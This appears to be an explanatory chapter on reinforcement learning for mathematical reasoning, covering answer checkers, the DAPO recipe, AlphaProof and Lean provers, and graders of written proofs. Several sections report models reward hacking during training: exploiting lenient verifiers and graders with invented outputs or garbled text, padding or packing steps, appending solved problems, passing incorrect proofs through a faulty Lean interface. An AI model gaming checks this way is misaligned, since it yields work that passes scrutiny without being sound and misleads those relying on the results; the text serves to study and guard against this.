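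Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on model solutions to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the reference, after confirming on 1,000 examples that these agreed closely with human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

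Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses that one checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were correct. This doesn't contradict the 14%, which is a share of all correct responses rather than of rejected ones.

Xin tested checkers without using a model, by rewriting known answers in ways that preserve their meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures for the default version of Math-Verify, a widely used checker. These percentages don't predict error rates in training, because models don't produce every kind of rewriting equally often. A model's score can still depend on the choice of checker, since two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of cases.

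If the checker's errors were random, rejecting 14% of correct answers and accepting almost no wrong ones would only shrink the average update to about 86% of its proper size. The harm is greater on hard problems, where a group may contain only one correct rollout, and rejecting it leaves the group with no signal. Early in a training run by Xu and colleagues, the checker marked no rollout correct for 50% of the problems, while language-model graders marked none correct for 35%. About 15% of the problems therefore gave no signal only because the checker rejected correct answers.

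Verifiers accept wrong answers less often than they reject correct ones, but wrong acceptances can do more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier with built-in errors. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and became nearly as accurate as they did with a perfect verifier. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every rollout was earning full reward by about step 50, and progress stalled.

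In some experiments, the verifier accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, though their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they learned to write program code followed by an invented output, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on whether the behaviour that triggered the error also interfered with solving the problem, and the verifier's initial error rate did not predict it.

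Existing checkers have systematic errors of this kind. One that Xin tested allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was at least 10,000, and none when the correct value was smaller. The flaw cannot affect AIME-style answers, which stop at 999, but it could affect counting problems with large answers.

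A language model can recheck answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues tried this while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with rules alone and to 57.3% with the recheck, which added about 26% to training time. They then fine-tuned the grading model, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that the grader accepted, and the best average fell to 55.6%. In separate tests, graders of this type readily accepted empty characters and garbled text. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict how well it will work in training, because training rewards the model for any wrong answer the grader accepts.

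### Changes to the recipe

A format reward makes answers easier to check, but it soon has little effect on training. Once every rollout in a group uses the required format, they all receive the same format reward, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. Some runs omit the format reward. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained two 7-billion-parameter models using only the checker's result as the reward.

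Rewards for style can reduce accuracy. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

Yu and colleagues published one of the most detailed accounts of what such changes achieve. Ordinary GRPO brought their model, Qwen2.5-32B, to only 30% on AIME 2024, well below the 47% that DeepSeek-AI had reported for the same base model. They then added five changes one after another:

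| Recipe | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit (Clip-Higher) | 38% |
| + penalise responses that approach the limit | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + discard groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Two of the changes concern length. By default, a response that hit the length limit was marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound so far. Excluding these responses from the update removed that noise. The later penalty discourages long responses before they reach the limit. It starts at 16,384 tokens and increases linearly to a full point at 20,480. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct solution of 18,432 tokens receives 0.5.

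Clip-Higher raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's previous probability. Weighting all tokens equally removes GRPO's division by response length. Yu and colleagues kept this change mainly because it made training more stable.

The largest gain, eight points, came with dynamic sampling, a form of filtering by difficulty. The training software keeps generating rollouts until the batch contains only problems that the current model solves sometimes but not always. Unlike a fixed list of moderately hard problems, this selection changes as the model improves. It also requires more sampling, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns. If 44% of groups have no effect, as Bay and Yearick calculated for one dataset, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts. But Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed,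 because the model needed fewer steps.

The table is better evidence than a single run, since each row differs from the previous one by a single change. However, the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes. Averaging over 32 attempts per problem reduces sampling noise, but the exam has only 30 problems and another training run might come out differently, so gains of one or two points could easily be noise. Yu and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the same exam during training, so 50% may be slightly optimistic. In their runs, the final reward on the training problems often had little relation to accuracy on other problems, which they interpret as overfitting. A rising reward therefore doesn't show that a model is getting better at mathematics in general.

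These changes have become standard. Egashira and colleagues note that DAPO is the default in TRL, a popular training library. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling and clipping but gives more weight to difficult problems.

### Does self-correction emerge from the reward?

Partway through its training, R1-Zero was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the first step. DeepSeek-AI presented this "aha moment" as evidence that reinforcement learning leads a model to correct itself without being taught to. The preprint, as quoted in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), described a model learning to give a problem more thinking time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek-AI toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like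 after peer reviewers commented. The revised text identifies the moment with a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait".

According to the *Nature* supplement, three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "however", "but" and "check", and the number of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. Because this is a total count, longer responses would have raised it even if the model reflected no more often per page. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The developers doubled the length limit at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the increase, but only a parallel run with the old limit could confirm that.

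Yu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that training produced kinds of reasoning that were absent at first. They saw virtually no checking or backtracking early in training but clear cases later. In one, the model calculated that 54.75 residents of a town owned all four items in the problem, noted that the number of people must be whole, and tried another method. This self-correction was useful because the model had found a real error. But a few examples from late in training cannot show that the base model never does the same.

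Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already produces "aha moments". This is unsurprising, because DeepSeek-AI reports in the supplement that the base model had seen a lot of written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI also describes reinforcement learning there as picking out and improving good solutions from the plausible ones that such a model can already write.

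The two observations are compatible. Suppose a base model checks its work in one response out of a thousand. Someone who reads a few dozen responses will probably see no checking. But each step of the DAPO run sampled 8,192 responses, and about eight of those would include checking. If those eight reach the correct answer more often than the others, training will make checking more common, and after many steps it will look like a new ability.

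Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen2.5-3B, which already checked its work and backtracked, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. The reward was the same throughout, so the difference came from what the models did before reinforcement learning began. In this experiment, a final-answer reward made self-correction common only when the model already had the habit.

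## Training on machine-checked proofs

A final-answer reward can go to a solution with a faulty argument, as the x³ = x example showed. In Lean, one invalid step makes the whole proof fail. Lean also shows exactly what remains to be proved after every step, and a training program can use that information.

### Proving as a series of decisions

To treat proving as reinforcement learning, developers take the state to be the list of goals still open and an action to be a tactic. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new goals. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe an open system modelled on AlphaProof. One of their examples is the theorem that if n is a natural number greater than 0, then n < 2n. The proof goes as follows:

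1. One tactic names the assumption n > 0, which leaves the goal n < 2n.
2. A second splits this goal into the case n = 0 and the case n = k + 1.
3. In the first case, the assumption has become 0 > 0, which is impossible. The goal, 0 < 2 × 0, is the same false statement, so the assumption closes it.
4. In the second case, the goal is k + 1 < 2(k + 1), which for whole numbers means k + 2 ≤ 2(k + 1). A tactic proposes going through some middle number m, which gives the goals k + 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 2(k + 1).
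5. The next tactic sets m to k + 2. The first of the two goals is now k + 2 ≤ k + 2, and one more tactic closes it.
6. For the other goal, a tactic rewrites 2(k + 1) as a sum, and another introduces the helper fact 1 ≤ k + 1, which takes one tactic to prove. Adding k + 1 to both sides of that fact finishes the proof.

The two cases in step 2 don't depend on each other, so a program can work on them separately, in either order. It cannot separate the two goals in step 4 until it has chosen m, because a value of m that makes one goal easy to prove may make the other false.

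NanoProof's reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the number of tactics on its longest branch. The proof above uses ten tactics, with seven on the longest branch, so its reward is −7. Lean's linarith tactic proves simple inequalities automatically, so naming the assumption and then calling linarith proves the theorem in two steps, for a reward of −2. A pass-or-fail reward would be the same for both proofs. Subtracting a point per step favours the short one, which is also easier to find again. If a model picked each right tactic half of the time, it would write the two-step proof in 25% of its attempts and a seven-step one in under 1%.

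### AlphaProof's network and search

AlphaProof's reward also includes a penalty for each tactic. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests tactics and a search program tries them in Lean.

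Hubert and colleagues report in the article's supplement that the network has 3 billion parameters. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives 30 billion, apparently in error. Given a goal, the network proposes six tactics and estimates how many steps the rest of the proof will take. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on a dataset of 300 billion tokens and then on 300,000 goal-tactic pairs from Mathlib.

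The search builds a tree of goals by repeating a cycle called a simulation:

1. **Select.** Starting at the theorem, the program follows promising tactics down to a goal that it has not yet explored.
2. **Expand.** The network proposes tactics for that goal. Lean runs them, and the program discards those that fail.
3. **Update.** The network's estimates for the new goals change the estimates for every goal above them.

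*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the selection rule for an open prover of the same design. A tactic's score is 0.99^s, where s is the estimated number of steps still needed after it, plus a bonus for tactics that the network rates as probable but the search has seldom tried. Before the bonus, the score is 0.95 with five steps remaining and 0.74 with thirty. If a tactic leaves several goals that all need proof, the search favours the hardest, because the longest branch determines the reward and proving the easy goals is useless if the hardest cannot be proved.

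The search also needs a rule for when to generate new tactics instead of pursuing the ones it has. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues give, AlphaProof's settings allow a second batch of six tactics for a goal only after about 2,150 visits.

When a search succeeds, the proof becomes training data. The network learns to imitate its tactics and to predict how many steps remained from each point. As in STaR, failed attempts have no direct effect, but here the successful ones come from a search, which matters for whether training can take a model beyond what it could already do.

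Suppose a proof needs ten tactics and the network gives each right one a probability of 10%. Writing the whole proof in one go would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. A search that could always recognise a right step would need about ten proposals per step, or a hundred in total. Real searches need more, because a tactic that Lean accepts may not help complete the proof. They can still find proofs that the network would practically never write from start to finish, and training then makes those proofs more probable. However, the network still has to propose the individual tactics.

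### Turning a million problems into eighty million

Mathlib contains far too few theorems for training on this scale. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes fine-tuning the company's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million statements, an average of 80 per problem.

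AlphaProof needs only the statements, since it finds the proofs itself. Many translations are bound to be wrong, but this does limited harm during training. Half of the attempts try to disprove the statement, so even a false translation can yield a valid proof to learn from. Once AlphaProof has disproved a statement, that statement's weight in the choice of future problems drops to zero. If a translation has become trivially easy, AlphaProof proves it every time, and its weight drops to a thousandth of an interesting problem's weight.

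AlphaProof gives a tenth of the full weight to statements it has neither proved nor disproved after its first attempts. Most effort therefore goes to problems it sometimes solves, as with dynamic sampling in DAPO. AlphaProof also searches longer on hard problems. It runs 250 simulations on the first attempt and 17% more after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures.

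AlphaProof required a great deal of computing. Kripner and Straka list its reported budget in TPU-days, each of which is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning.

NanoProof applies the method with far less computation. Kripner and Straka roughly estimate that all of its training and evaluation took about 1/17,000 of the computation used for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning alone. NanoProof used 97,000 statements that others had already translated, and it solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems within 16 attempts.

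### Training on variants of a single problem

If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem itself. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. A model generates millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases or weaker forms, and AlphaProof tries to prove them and learns from its successes.

In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, Rute (2024) explains why this could work better than repeated attempts. No information carries over between separate attempts. A tree search does better because attempts share their first steps, but a discovery in one branch still doesn't help in another. Training stores discoveries in the network's parameters, where every later attempt can use them. The variants serve the same purpose as the easier problems in the earlier three-step example.

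The supplement gives solve rates on past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems at four levels of computing per problem:

| Method and compute per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

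On problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, the solve rate in number theory rose from 39.5% with 12 TPU-hours of search to 66.7% with 500 TPU-days of training on problem variants. In geometry, it fell from 39.5% to 35.0%.

These figures don't separate the effect of training from that of extra computing, because even the smaller training budget is 100 times the larger search budget. In algebra, training looks like the better use of computing. A 360-fold increase in search added 8 points, and the next 100-fold increase, used for training, added 15. In number theory, search looks better, adding 23 points to training's 9. Separating the two effects would require running the search alone for 50 TPU-days per problem.

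### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of the three was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants, who have two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes and spent up to three days on the others, training on variants of the problems during that time. People also translated the problems into Lean.

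Lean checks a proof of a stated theorem, but several of the problems asked contestants to find an answer first. A reader quotes the article's account of this step in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, an online thread that Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, opened in 2025. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers, using Python to experiment, and the candidates included the correct answer for all four problems that required one. The final theorem for problem 2, for example, states that (1, 1) is the only solution. The result therefore depended on an ordinary language model to propose answers as well as on formal proof.

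AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. This is consistent with the table above, where it solved only a fifth of past combinatorics problems even with 500 TPU-days on each.

### What the step charge teaches

Wang and colleagues used their framework to study how training changes a prover. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1, first learned from existing Lean proofs and then went through five stages of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 competition problems. With the same search settings and 32 attempts per problem, it solved 152 of miniF2F's 244 test problems (62.3%) before reinforcement learning and 195 (79.9%) after.

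Reinforcement learning therefore added 43 problems that the fine-tuned model had not solved within 32 long searches each. The model still solved 151 of the original 152 problems at both later stages that Wang and colleagues compared. By contrast, letting the finished model search 16 times longer raised the total only from 188 to 195. Switching off the network's estimates of the remaining steps lowered the total from 195 to 193 and made the proofs slightly longer. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that most of the gain came from better tactics rather than more search.

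On the 151 shared problems, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps before training to 5.2 after. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to better organised proofs, in which the model states a useful intermediate result and then proves it. But the median length of a step also rose from 19 characters to 66, and the median time Lean took to run a step rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. Multiplying the average number of steps by the median time per step gives very roughly 260 milliseconds per proof before training and 225 after, so proofs took Lean almost as long to run as before.

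Packing several operations into one step is a mild form of reward hacking. The penalty applies to each step regardless of its contents, so using fewer, larger steps improves the reward without simplifying the proof. Wang and colleagues suggest penalizing running time or text length instead.

AlphaProof also produces short proofs that rely on powerful steps. In Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO, the task is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d with sum 1. The first main step of AlphaProof's proof uses the weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second proves the remaining polynomial inequality with an automatic tactic, whose hints include the cubes of a − b, b − c and c − d. A human solver might use the same idea in the first step, but most of a written solution would be the algebra that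 the tactic does inside Lean.

With formal proofs, a program can also remove unnecessary steps by deleting a step and having Lean check whether the proof still works. Kripner and Straka do this before saving proofs for training, and shortened 59% of those with more than one tactic. A proof that x² + 49 factors over the complex numbers went from 30 tactics to three.

### Models that write whole proofs

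In other provers, a language model writes a complete proof without a search tree, Lean checks it, and the reward is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this kind of pass-or-fail reward as typical of reinforcement learning for theorem proving. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) used Lean's verdict as the reward in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*. The later DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover combine reinforcement learning with a chain of thought.

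Developers can train a model that writes whole proofs much as they train one to give final answers, with Lean replacing the answer checker, and they can start from a strong general model. But the model has to work out for itself which goals are open after each tactic, since Lean gives no feedback until the end. The reward is also cruder, because a proof that fails at its last step gets the same 0 as one that makes no sense.

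Reinforcement learning with machine-checked proofs produced a small gain in one direct comparison. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tested two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with 32 attempts per problem. On miniF2F, the version with supervised fine-tuning alone solved 46.2% of problems, and the version with reinforcement learning solved 48%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, they solved 14.3% and 16%, respectively.

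Whole-proof models have since caught up with search-based provers of similar size. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, again with 32 attempts on miniF2F, the 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover solved 75.6% and 78.3% of the problems, close to Reaper-1's 79.9%. Pythagoras-Prover, a whole-proof system from 2026, did best, solving 86.1% with 4 billion parameters. The comparison is unequal, however, because each Reaper-1 attempt is a search of up to 8,192 simulations.

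The strongest provers of 2026 are far ahead of all these. According to leaderboard figures in *Numina Fuse* (2026), by the end of September five systems had reported solving all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalised Putnam problems. Reaper-1 solved 21 of the 660 problems in an earlier version. A leaderboard score doesn't show how a system was built, so it is weak evidence about any particular reward. The smaller provers provide better evidence, because their developers have published their training methods and compared models before and after training.

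### Rewarding individual steps

Lean's error messages contain more information than a single pass or fail. Kim and Yun turned them into a process reward for whole-proof models. Their program divides each proof into tactics and scores them:

- If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1.
- If it fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
- The first faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1, since the later steps build on an invalid one.

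The program subtracts the group's average pass rate from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token normally names the tactic and so determines what kind of step follows.

Suppose one proof in a group of four passes. The average pass rate is 0.25, so tactics in the successful proof get an extra 0.75. In the failed proofs, sound tactics get an extra −0.30 and faulty ones −0.35. Adding these to a failed proof's ordinary advantage of −0.58 gives totals of −0.88 and −0.93, so a sound tactic in a failed proof is discouraged almost as strongly as a faulty one. The method differs more from ordinary GRPO when all four proofs fail, because GRPO then provides no training signal, while this method gives sound tactics −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1.

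Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 problems. One was STP-Lean and the other was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after extra fine-tuning. With 64 attempts per problem, the results were:

| Model and test | Before | GRPO, pass or fail | With step rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
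| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

With 32 attempts, step rewards beat GRPO in all four cases, but only by 0.8 to 1.4 points. On miniF2F, 1.3 points is about three problems. The standard deviations in the last column are 0.3 to 0.5 points.

Telling sound steps from faulty ones also seems unlikely to explain the gain. When Kim and Yun gave both kinds the same penalty, STP-Lean scored 58.7% on miniF2F with 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% for the main method, and did slightly better than the main method with 32. Lowering the score of faulty steps to −0.5 left the main method's 64-attempt result unchanged. The placement of the reward mattered more, since spreading it over all the tokens of a tactic gave 57.8%, no better than plain GRPO. The extra weight on the choice of tactic, or the signal from groups of failures, may explain much of the improvement.

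A tactic can be valid but useless, so checking the validity of each step, even perfectly, does not show whether it helps the proof. For example, rewriting a + b as b + a and back again is valid but makes no progress. AlphaProof estimates how many steps remain, which gives a measure of usefulness, but this estimate is learned and can be wrong, whereas Lean checks validity exactly.

### What a sound checker leaves open

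A translation can change a problem, so Lean may accept a proof that doesn't solve the original one. This wastes some effort in training, but it gives a false result in a test. Translating by hand reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Kripner and Straka note that other researchers had to correct errors in the Lean version of miniF2F.

Success is also rare at the start. A model with no knowledge of Lean would almost never write a valid tactic, so all the search-based systems here begin with supervised training. Before its first stage of reinforcement learning, Reaper-1 could solve 19% of its training problems, which gave it thousands of proofs to learn from. Its developers then doubled the number of search simulations with each new stage, from 512 to 8,192.

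Provers also depend on the Mathlib library. Stating a theorem requires a definition of every object in it, and someone must first write any that Mathlib lacks. Proofs rely on existing lemmas too. Reaper-1 uses a separate model to pick relevant lemmas for each goal, and Reaper-1's score fell from 79.9% to 67.6% when one of Lean's simple built-in selectors replaced that model. Changes to the library can also break existing proofs and statements. A reader in the AlphaProof thread copied one of the published proofs into a current version of Lean and got an error because one of its tactics had changed. Kripner and Straka had to leave out 5,529 statements that did not work with their version.

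Incorrect proofs can pass even though Lean's kernel is reliable, because training programs often connect to Lean through other software. An early version of the interface that NanoProof used did not have the kernel check each step. The prover found 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F validation problems that the interface accepted. Kripner and Straka print one of them, which Lean itself rejected. Nobody had taught the model to look for such gaps, but a search that tries enough tactics will find them, and training reinforces whatever passes.

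Developers guard against this by checking finished proofs separately from the search program. Kripner and Straka have the kernel check what each tactic adds, then export every finished proof as an ordinary Lean file and verify it independently. Wang and colleagues block placeholder tactics during the search, replay each successful proof from the original theorem, and train only on proofs that pass Lean's normal checks.

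## Training on graded written proofs and steps

Lean checks only proofs written in Lean, while most mathematicians write in prose. Comparing final answers isn't enough to check prose proofs either. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes two competition problems that illustrate this. One asks for a proof that, for fixed k and d, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed d once the odd number n is large enough, so it has no final answer to compare. The other, Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, asks which pairs of positive integers meet a certain condition. The answer, (1, 1), is easy to guess, and nearly all the work is in proving that no other pair meets the condition.

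Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws. Developers therefore train a separate grader, or give a strong model a marking scheme, and use the marks as the reward.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined a small model trained with a final-answer reward. This baseline was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion parameters) after 200 steps of PPO on about 9,000 problems. Four annotators read solutions that reached the right answer and found six recurring kinds of faulty reasoning. The most common was ignoring a condition, for example by dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Another was the Miracle Step, in which the right result appears without a valid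 derivation. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair, checked it only for n = 1, and declared it the only solution.

Mang and colleagues investigated where such answers come from by making the model answer without any working and collecting its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. They suspect the model had memorised some answers before reinforcement learning, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. A final-answer reward reinforces a correct answer equally whether the model recalled or derived it.

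Their alternative was a Rubric Reward Model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem and scored sample solutions against it from 0 to 10. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce these scores, and its scores then replaced the final-answer reward. All other training settings stayed the same.

Mang and colleagues compared the two trained models by verified pass@1024, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. (CoT-pass@k, used to compare trained and base models, is similar.) On AIME 2024, the baseline scored 26.7% and the rubric-trained model scored 62.6%. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

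Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%, but this means little because random guessing would solve about 64% of AIME problems in that many attempts. The reasoning must therefore be checked, which makes the result depend on the judge. Human annotators largely agreed with Gemini's judgements (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts even one solution. If the judge accepted 5% of unsound solutions, a problem with 20 unsound solutions that reach the right answer would count as solved 64% of the time. The fall in Miracle Steps is firmer evidence, since a single mistaken judgement barely changes it.

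The experiment also cannot separate the effect of rubrics from the effect of Gemini's ability, because Gemini both wrote the rubrics and supplied the training scores. Mang and colleagues wanted to compare rubrics with direct scoring by Gemini but found it too expensive. They estimate that scoring every step would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, while writing a rubric takes one.

The Rubric Reward Model detected unsound solutions with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing model that scores steps. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

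### Scoring each step

Rewards for individual steps came before rubrics for whole solutions. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school word problems and human labels to compare feedback on answers with feedback on steps. Answer accuracy was similar, but feedback on steps made the reasoning sounder. In their best system, 3.4% of solutions with a correct answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

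In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels that mark solution steps as right, wrong or neutral. They used it to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is right. When this model chose from 1,860 solutions to each MATH problem, its choice was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained to judge only final results. They used the scores to choose among solutions, not to reward the model that wrote them.

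Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, a method covered in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), generates labels automatically. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer can serve as the step's label. If three of eight attempts are right, the step scores 0.375. The score measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is valid, so a wrong step can score well if later steps undo the error.

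*LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in prose. On four of five benchmarks, graders trained on these labels did better than graders trained on PRM800K. The gain may come partly from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels, and there was no comparison with the same proofs labelled by a language model to test this. Unlike the tactic rewards that Kim and Yun took directly from Lean, this method needs Lean only to prepare the training data.

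Step scores have another weakness as a reward, because the designer has to combine them into one number and the model controls the number of steps. Averaging the scores rewards the model for padding its solution. If two of ten steps are wrong, the average is 0.8, and adding ten trivial correct steps raises it to 0.9 without fixing either error. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports such padding in runs where the step average made up 40% of the reward. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, when it split simple additions into several calculations.

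Adding the step scores together favours whatever kind of step scores highest. In experiments in *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to write many deliberation steps and fewer steps that attempted the solution. With a different baseline, which penalised solutions with more steps, the model learned to put everything into one very long step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another possible reward, the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. This is negative unless the step is certain to be correct, so adding a step lowers the total even if the step is 95% likely to be correct.

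Some exploits are cruder. In other *ScalePRM* runs, the model attempted the given problem, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and received full reward from the grader. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that rewards rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell.

One remedy, proposed in *Stop Summation*, is to value a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so that padding cannot hide an error. Another, used in *H$^2$R* (2026), is to give no reward for reasoning when the final answer is wrong. Without this rule, 34.2% of wrong solutions received high marks for reasoning. The trained model scored 45.7% with the rule and 39.1% when the reasoning and answer rewards were simply added. These percentages correspond to 21 and 18 problems out of 46, so the difference may be only three problems. The rule also requires a known final answer, which many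 proof problems don't have.

DeepSeek-AI tried process rewards while developing R1 and dropped them. Its R1 preprint cites reward hacking and the difficulty of both defining steps in general reasoning and labelling their correctness at scale.

### How closely graders agree with experts

Marks for whole proofs are useful as a reward only if they are close to those a mathematician would give. Ma and colleagues built ProofBench to measure how close they are. It contains 435 solutions by three language models to 145 competition problems, with each solution marked from 0 to 7 by an expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable. When two experts marked the same solution, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

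The information a grader received made a large difference. For OpenAI's o3 model, the results were:

| Information given to o3 | Mean error (points) | Average overscoring (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Plus a reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Plus a marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Plus both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

ProofGrader, the best version, gives o3 both documents and combines several independent gradings. Its mean error is 0.926 points. Ma and colleagues tested it by having graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for human experts. Ma and colleagues' conference poster includes a proof from the 2025 IMO that an expert marked 6 out of 7. The fine-grained grader also gave it 6, while the pass-or-fail grader gave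 it 0. Pass-or-fail marking has the same drawback in Lean, where a nearly correct proof also gets no credit.

Subtle errors remain difficult to detect. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs*, planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the expert marks as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. Their own method has a model write an argument for each possible mark and then compares the arguments, using more computation on close cases. Its grading error was 14% lower than ProofGrader's.

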